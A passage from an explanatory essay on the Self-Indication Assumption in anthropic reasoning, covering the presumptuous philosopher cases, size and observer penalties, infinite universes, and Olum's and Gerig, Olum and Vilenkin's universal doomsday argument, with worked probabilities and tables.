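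Others have been less dismissive. Haggstrom calls the penalty a vaguely Occam-like principle and isn't sure that Bostrom and Ćirković's rejection of it is convincing. Neal thinks it "rather contrived", but says that it raises a crucial question about where the priors of cosmological theories come from. Our priors about where eels spawn can draw on what we know about other fish and ocean currents. Even our most basic biases about such things probably come from natural selection, which gives us some reason to trust them. We have no comparable basis for priors about the shape of the universe.

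Suppose that space is a torus according to one theory and a sphere according to another, and everyone agrees that the torus must have a trillion times the sphere's volume. Neal thinks it would be equally arbitrary to start with the sphere a trillion times more probable or to start with the two equally probable.

He also points out that a theory can easily acquire more observers. Supporters of the smaller universe could add a trillion similar universes to their theory, differing only in how random events turned out. This would make the theory less elegant, but that is a small drawback compared with odds of a trillion to one against it. Under SIA, the addition would always make the theory more probable, and the crank's planes are an extreme example. A size penalty would cancel the gain if it also covered the extra universes. This argument seems to deserve more weight than the story of the stranger,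 though it still defends the penalty by its results.

Bostrom and Ćirković's remaining objection is that the penalty changes their story. They brought in symmetry so that the physicists would have clear theoretical grounds for giving T1 and T2 similar priors. If that situation is possible, we can ask what SIA would recommend in it, whatever priors we should have in real life. Monton agrees that Olum's only answer to the story as written is to accept its conclusion. The penalty could show only that real physicists should never have those priors.

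### A second presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković then describe a case in which the size penalty makes no difference. By 2200 physicists have dropped T1 and T2 and are considering T3 and T4, which are about equally simple and fit the evidence equally well. Both imply a cosmos of the same enormous size, with many quintillions of civilisations, but observers are a trillion times denser on T4. Civilisations are so far apart on either theory that there is almost no chance of a second one within our horizon, so our failure to see one doesn't rule out either theory. The philosopher tells the physicists that the probability of T3 is one in a trillion.

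This time the physicists offer him a bet. They will pay him $1,000 if their experiment favours T4, and he will pay them $10,000 if it favours T3. He should accept any such bet as long as he thinks the chance of losing is below 1 in 11, so he gladly takes it, and loses. The experiment has a one in a million chance of giving a misleading result. The result therefore multiplies the odds on T3 by about a million:

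$$10^{-12} \times 10^{6} = 10^{-6}.$$

He still thinks the probability of T3 is only about one in a million, and he accepts the same bet on a second experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković leave him there, making a fool of himself. If the second experiment also favours T3, and its errors are independent of the first one's, his probabilities compare as follows with those of a physicist who rejects SIA:

| Stage | Philosopher's probability for T3 | Physicist's probability for T3 |
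|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment | one in a trillion | 1/2 |
| After one result for T3 | about one in a million | about 99.9999% |
| After two results for T3 | about 1/2 | all but about one in a trillion |

By then he has lost $20,000 and should refuse a third bet on the same terms. Evidence can change his mind, but he needs two results for T3 to become about as confident of it as the physicist was at the start, and a third to become about as confident as the physicist was after one.

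The size penalty can't help him because the universe is the same size in T3 and T4. In the formula above, $N(h)/V(h)$ is the density of observers, so SIA with a size penalty favours theories in proportion to that density. A theory with a trillion times the density is therefore still favoured by a factor of a trillion, whatever the size of the universe.

Neal thinks that Bostrom and Ćirković were wrong to treat the two stories alike, and that SIA's preference for denser populations may well be justified. He imagines that a dozen intelligent "companions" live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The ones in the Sun know nothing about us at first, and then discover that there are people on Earth. Any given star is a trillion times more likely to have a civilisation on T4 than on T3, so the discovery should raise their odds on T4 by a factor of a trillion. They can work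 this out without SIA, just as you could learn something about how common a fish is by finding one in the first lake you search. Once we have talked to them, we have the same evidence as they do, so it would be odd for us to reach a different conclusion.

A follower of SSA could avoid this disagreement by including the star-beings in the reference class. Civilisations are so rare in this story that nearly all observers would live in stars, and you would be a trillion times more likely to find yourself on a planet under T4. The follower of SSA would then agree with the philosopher, but would go back to even odds if there were no star-beings. Neal objects that the number of creatures living in stars seems irrelevant to how common planet-dwellers are.

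The star-beings give no such support to the original philosopher. They are just as likely to find people near their star if T1 is true as if T2 is, so finding us gives them no evidence about which is true, unless they already use SIA or something like it. If Neal is right, SIA with a size penalty treats both pairs of theories correctly, and it is not a defect that it fails to vindicate the second philosopher. Neal admits that some unease may remain when the factor is a trillion, rather than the 10 to 100 of Marochnik's galaxy theory, and anyone who shares Bostrom and Ćirković's intuition will object much more strongly.

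### A penalty for observers

The obvious way to block the second philosopher's argument is to give theories lower priors the more observers they imply. Bostrom and Ćirković call this observer penalty the OLUM\*-prior. It makes T4's prior a trillion times lower than T3's, and SIA cancels the difference, so the physicists are back to even odds. But in their closing summary, Bostrom and Ćirković say that this penalty is no better justified than the other penalty, and that by cancelling SIA it takes us back to where we started.

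Humanity's future shows what they mean. Take again the 5% chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and the 95% chance that 200 trillion will. SIA's factor cancelled the one from birth rank, but an observer penalty divides by the number of people once more:

$$P(h \mid \text{rank}) \propto \frac{q(h)}{N(h)} \times N(h) \times \frac{1}{N(h)} = \frac{q(h)}{N(h)}.$$

The probability of the short future is then

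$$\frac{0.05/(200\ \text{billion})}{0.05/(200\ \text{billion}) + 0.95/(200\ \text{trillion})} \approx 0.98,$$

which is exactly the doomsday argument's figure. The size penalty doesn't do this. The universe is equally large whether humanity dies out early or late, so the penalty is the same for both futures and the risk stays at 5%.

| Question | SIA alone | SIA and size penalty | SIA and observer penalty |
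|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on T2 over T1 (larger universe) | a trillion to 1 | even | even |
| Odds on T4 over T3 (denser population) | a trillion to 1 | a trillion to 1 | even |
| Probability of the short human future | 5% | 5% | 98% |

A defender of SIA has some reason to apply the observer penalty only to theories of physics, and not to forecasts about humanity. If a coin is fair, or astronomers know how often large asteroids hit the Earth, you can't lower the probability of an outcome merely because many people would exist after it. Neal's doubts about cosmological priors suggest that fundamental theories are different, since there may be no known frequencies to fix their probabilities, which leaves more room for a penalty.

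However, the restriction would conflict with one of Olum's other answers. Marochnik's theory is a theory of physics, and in the example where 1% of stars are in the special zone, it implies a hundredth as many observers as its rival. A penalty based on the number of observers would favour it by a hundred to one, and SIA would bring the odds back to even. Finding the Sun in the zone would then make the theory about 99% probable, which is the answer Leslie wanted and Olum argued against with his two kinds of galaxy. A penalty based on size would leave the theory at 50%, because it and its rival agree about the size of the galaxy.

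Physics may also determine how long humanity lasts. In Haggstrom's story, the two remaining theories predict different dates for the end of the world and humanity. SIA alone leaves the theories equally likely. An observer penalty would make the shorter-lived world a trillion times more likely, even if we applied the penalty only to theories of physics.

If "size" included duration as well as volume, the size penalty would also undermine SIA's answer to the doomsday argument. To keep that answer, a defender of SIA would have to penalise theories for the amount of space they propose but not for the amount of time. Olum's example of the stranger gives no reason to treat space and time differently.

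## What happens when the number of observers may be infinite

The presumptuous philosopher's first two theories, T1 and T2, both imply a finite universe. SIA leads to a more extreme result when the number of observers may be infinite. If you give this possibility any probability above zero, SIA makes you certain of it. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, calls this one of Leslie's favourite objections.

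To see why, suppose that one theory implies $n$ observers and its rival implies $N$, and that the rival's prior is $\varepsilon$. SIA gives the rival a probability of

$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{\varepsilon N + (1-\varepsilon)\,n},$$

which approaches 1 as $N$ grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Bostrom imagines someone with amnesia who doesn't know her birth rank. She does know that a random process created all the observers, and that it was extremely unlikely to create infinitely many. Under SIA she would still be certain that it had.

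Bostrom considered whether a follower of SIA might discount very large shifts in probability, but he couldn't see how to do this without breaking basic Bayesian rules. Pointing out that in practice we know our approximate birth rank doesn't answer the objection, because the question is whether SIA is true, not whether it is useful in practice. A follower could also reply that infinities cause trouble throughout decision theory, as in Pascal's wager. Or they could agree with David Lewis that all possible worlds are real, in which case the conclusion is true. Bostrom thought the objection very serious but not conclusive.

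Bostrom returned to this problem in August 1998, in an online discussion with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson accepted that if infinite universes are possible, we are most probably in one. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, replied that SIA has a stronger implication, that you could sit in your armchair with your eyes closed and know for certain that the universe is infinite. He admitted that Lewis's view made this seem less absurd to him than it otherwise would. Hanson pointed out that the argument needs a prior above zero, and that a probability of one is not quite certainty. Bostrom was willing to say "probability one" instead, but doubted that any observation could then change the conclusion. Hanson (1998), in a message with the same title, answered that the prior could already reflect other evidence, and that such problems are typical of probabilities about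 infinities.

Hanson's first answer is weak. Astronomers could find evidence that space is finite, but a measurement with any chance of error won't lower the probability of an infinite universe to exactly zero, and SIA turns any remaining probability into certainty. His second answer is partly right. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (Gunter, 2019) separates two problems. Every current way of reasoning about your place in the world has trouble comparing infinite numbers of observers, but the certainty that the universe is infinite comes from SIA.

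The universe may well be infinite. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, notes that the most favoured cosmological theories imply infinitely many planets and stars. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but critics object to how SIA leads to it. A follower of SIA would be just as certain of it even if nearly all the evidence pointed to a finite universe.

Olum did not answer this objection in his preprint. The abstract of the 2002 version doesn't mention infinity either, and Bostrom and Ćirković, who cite that version by page, report no reply. Ćirković says that Olum avoids the problem, and that anyone who excludes infinite universes needs to explain why, since larger and larger finite universes seem to lead naturally to an infinite one.

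### Finite populations with no upper limit

SIA can break down even if you rule out infinite universes. Suppose you think that any finite number of observers is possible, and give each number $N$ a prior proportional to $1/N^2$. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite total, so you can scale these priors to add up to 1. SIA then multiplies each of them by $N$:

$$P(N \mid \text{I exist}) \propto N \times \frac{1}{N^2} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

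This is the series from the crank's case. Its sum grows without limit, so no scaling can make the probabilities add up to 1. If you set a maximum population and then keep raising it, the probability that the population lies in any particular finite range shrinks towards zero. The prior looks reasonable, and it falls faster than trust in the stranger's promises had to. But SIA gives usable probabilities only if the expected number of observers under the prior is finite, and here it is infinite.

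Olum rejected a prior of the form $1/N$ in another context. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument predicts how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far, and it starts with a prior proportional to $1/T$ for a total lifetime of $T$. Olum objected that this prior can't be normalised (scaled to add up to 1), so the chance of any finite range of lifetimes is zero. Gott suggested an upper limit of $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ years. With that limit, someone who watched the Berlin Wall go up in 1961 should have given it only about a one in a million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years, which Olum found unreasonable. He didn't consider that SIA could turn an ordinary prior into one that can't be normalised.

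The size penalty solves this problem if the populations differ only because the universes differ in size. It divides by $N$ before SIA multiplies by $N$, which leaves the original $1/N^2$. It doesn't help if the universes are the same size but differ in how crowded they are. Physics may limit the crowding, however. Ćirković argues that observers need energy to process information, so any region can support only so many of them. He meant this as an objection to SIA, but a maximum density would keep the sum finite for a universe of any given size.

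### Comparing universes by density

The size penalty has a less clear effect on the armchair argument. Since an infinite universe has infinite size, you could take the penalty to mean that its prior is zero. SIA could never raise that prior, and you would now be certain from your armchair that the universe is finite. A better way is to apply both adjustments to a finite region and then let the region grow. If $N_R(h)$ is the number of observers in a region of volume $V_R$, this gives

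$$P(h \mid \text{I exist}) \propto q(h) \times \lim_{V_R \to \infty} \frac{N_R(h)}{V_R},$$

where $q(h)$ is again the probability that the theory deserves on its other merits. For a finite universe, the region stops growing when it includes everything. An infinite universe then has no advantage over a finite one with the same density of observers, so the armchair argument fails. But this takes the size penalty for granted, and Olum gave little reason to accept it.

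Density also gives an answer when both universes are infinite. Suppose there is a civilisation in every galaxy on one theory, and in one galaxy in a million on the other. Both theories imply infinitely many observers, so the ratio SIA needs is undefined, and dividing each number by an infinite volume doesn't define it. Gunter compares this to catching a fish in a lake that contains infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones. You can't find the chance of catching a large fish by dividing one number by the other. But if you count observers in equally large regions of the two universes, then as the regions grow, the first theory gives about a million times as many observers as the second. Ćirković reports that in 2000 Bostrom suggested comparing densities to avoid problems with infinity.

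The second presumptuous philosopher's theories, T3 and T4, differ in how densely observers are spread, so comparing densities still favours T4 by a trillion to one if both universes are infinite. The first philosopher no longer has an argument, since T1 and T2 imply the same density. Making the universe infinite therefore doesn't help anyone who finds the second philosopher's conclusion absurd. Neal thought a preference for denser populations might be justified, however, so this result is not necessarily a fault.

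Another difficulty is that the method requires regions of the same size in both universes, and it isn't obvious what that means if the theories disagree about the number of dimensions of space, as they do in Gunter's example. Also, an infinite universe with a finite number of observers has an average observer density of zero, so the method rules it out without any observation.

Neal's full non-indexical conditioning doesn't require counting observers. It uses the probability that someone has exactly your memories, which can't be more than 1. In a small enough finite universe, this probability is about $N\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now each observer's chance of matching. An infinite universe can therefore gain a factor of at most about $1/(N\varepsilon)$ over the finite one, which is enormous but not infinite. The drawback is that observations can no longer help you decide between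 two infinite universes if each is varied enough to be certain to contain someone with your memories, because someone in each would see whatever you see.

In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), Olum argues that we have to expect to be typical, because otherwise no failed prediction could ever count against a theory. His example is the Higgs particle. Experiments had not found it at the time, and they seemed to rule out a mass as low as 75 GeV, because accelerators should already have produced many particles that light. But production is a matter of chance, so in an infinite universe some unlucky civilisations would have missed a light Higgs particle. If we might just as well be one of them, our failure to find a light Higgs particle is no evidence against it.

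### Large civilisations and universal doomsday

Olum's 2004 paper then argues that we aren't typical. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast. In most versions of the theory, this expansion always continues somewhere and produces infinite space. It makes no sense to pick one observer from an infinite number with equal chances, so Olum considers the observers in a large sphere and takes the limit as the sphere grows.

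Some civilisations must be billions of years older than ours and have had time to fill their galaxies. Our galaxy has about $10^{11}$ stars. If 1% have suitable planets, and each planet holds about as many people as the Earth, or $10^{10}$, a civilisation that fills the galaxy has $10^{19}$ members. Olum cautiously assumes that 90% of existing civilisations are still small, with $10^{10}$ members each. The fraction of individuals who belong to small civilisations is then about

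$$\frac{0.9 \times 10^{10}}{0.1 \times 10^{19}} \approx 10^{-8}.$$

We seem to be among that one in a hundred million. If a few civilisations spread to millions of galaxies, our position is even more unusual, and Olum puts the figure at one in a billion or less. He concludes that something must be wrong with our picture of the universe, our ideas about civilisations, or this way of reasoning. A finite universe would solve the problem only if it contained no more than about ten civilisations. The best explanation he can find is a series of obstacles, such as nuclear war. If only a tenth of civilisations get past each one, there might have to be nine of them.

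Ho and Monton (2004), in *Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation*, reply that an improbable observation need not refute a theory. Anyone who measures their living space to a millionth of a square foot will get a result shared by fewer than one observer in a billion. This defeats Olum's rule that we must reject any theory whose predictions fail at odds of a billion to one. Our position is still evidence, though, because it would be unsurprising if nearly all civilisations stayed small. Ho and Monton grant that such evidence can shift the odds between theories, and that the result then depends on the priors.

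SIA would cancel that shift. A theory on which many civilisations become large implies more observers, so SIA favours it as much as finding ourselves in a small civilisation counts against it. Olum doesn't include SIA among his possible solutions, though. He counts only observers who exist now, and says that the problem arises without counting possible ones.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), make this point about what they call the universal doomsday argument. An infinite universe contains civilisations just like ours with every possible lifespan, so the ordinary doomsday argument fails even without SIA, as it did for Bostrom's mixture of large and small species. But our early position is still evidence that civilisations *in general* are short-lived. It gives us more reason to worry that solar systems like ours usually have many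 undetected asteroids, but not that one particular asteroid is heading for the Earth, since that asteroid's orbit has no bearing on what happens elsewhere.

Let $f$ be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, with $N_L$ members each, while the rest have $N_S$. The average civilisation has $n(f) = fN_L + (1-f)N_S$ members, and the chance of being among the first $N_S$ members of your civilisation is $N_S/n(f)$. If civilisations are equally common whatever $f$ is, SIA multiplies the prior for each value of $f$ by $n(f)$:

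$$P(f \mid \text{early}) \propto \frac{N_S}{n(f)} \times n(f)\,P(f) \propto P(f).$$

Knobe and colleagues say that SIA cancels all forms of the doomsday argument in this way, because a universe with long-lived civilisations contains more individuals. In an infinite universe, "more individuals" has to mean more *per region*, since the total is infinite either way. The cancellation therefore depends on comparing densities. Knobe and colleagues don't discuss this dependence, and they set SIA aside as controversial, mainly because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment.

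Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how much the universal argument matters. Suppose that every value of $f$ is equally likely at first, and that long-lived civilisations have a million times as many members as short-lived ones. The probability that ours will be long-lived is then:

| Method | Probability of a long-lived civilisation |
|---|---|
| Before considering our early position | 50% |
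| Traditional doomsday argument | about one in a million |
| Universal doomsday argument | about 7% |
| Universal doomsday argument with SIA | 50% |

The universal argument is milder because it allows for many civilisations with different fates. It can still be severe with other priors. In one example, civilisations face only three threats on average, half survive each threat, and large numbers of threats are not too improbable. If long-lived civilisations are a billion times larger than short-lived ones, our chance of becoming one is about four in a million.

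Gerig and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would cancel the effect completely, but say that they "are not in agreement about it" and leave it out of their calculations. They also assume that the universe is finite or that someone has solved the problems of infinite universes.
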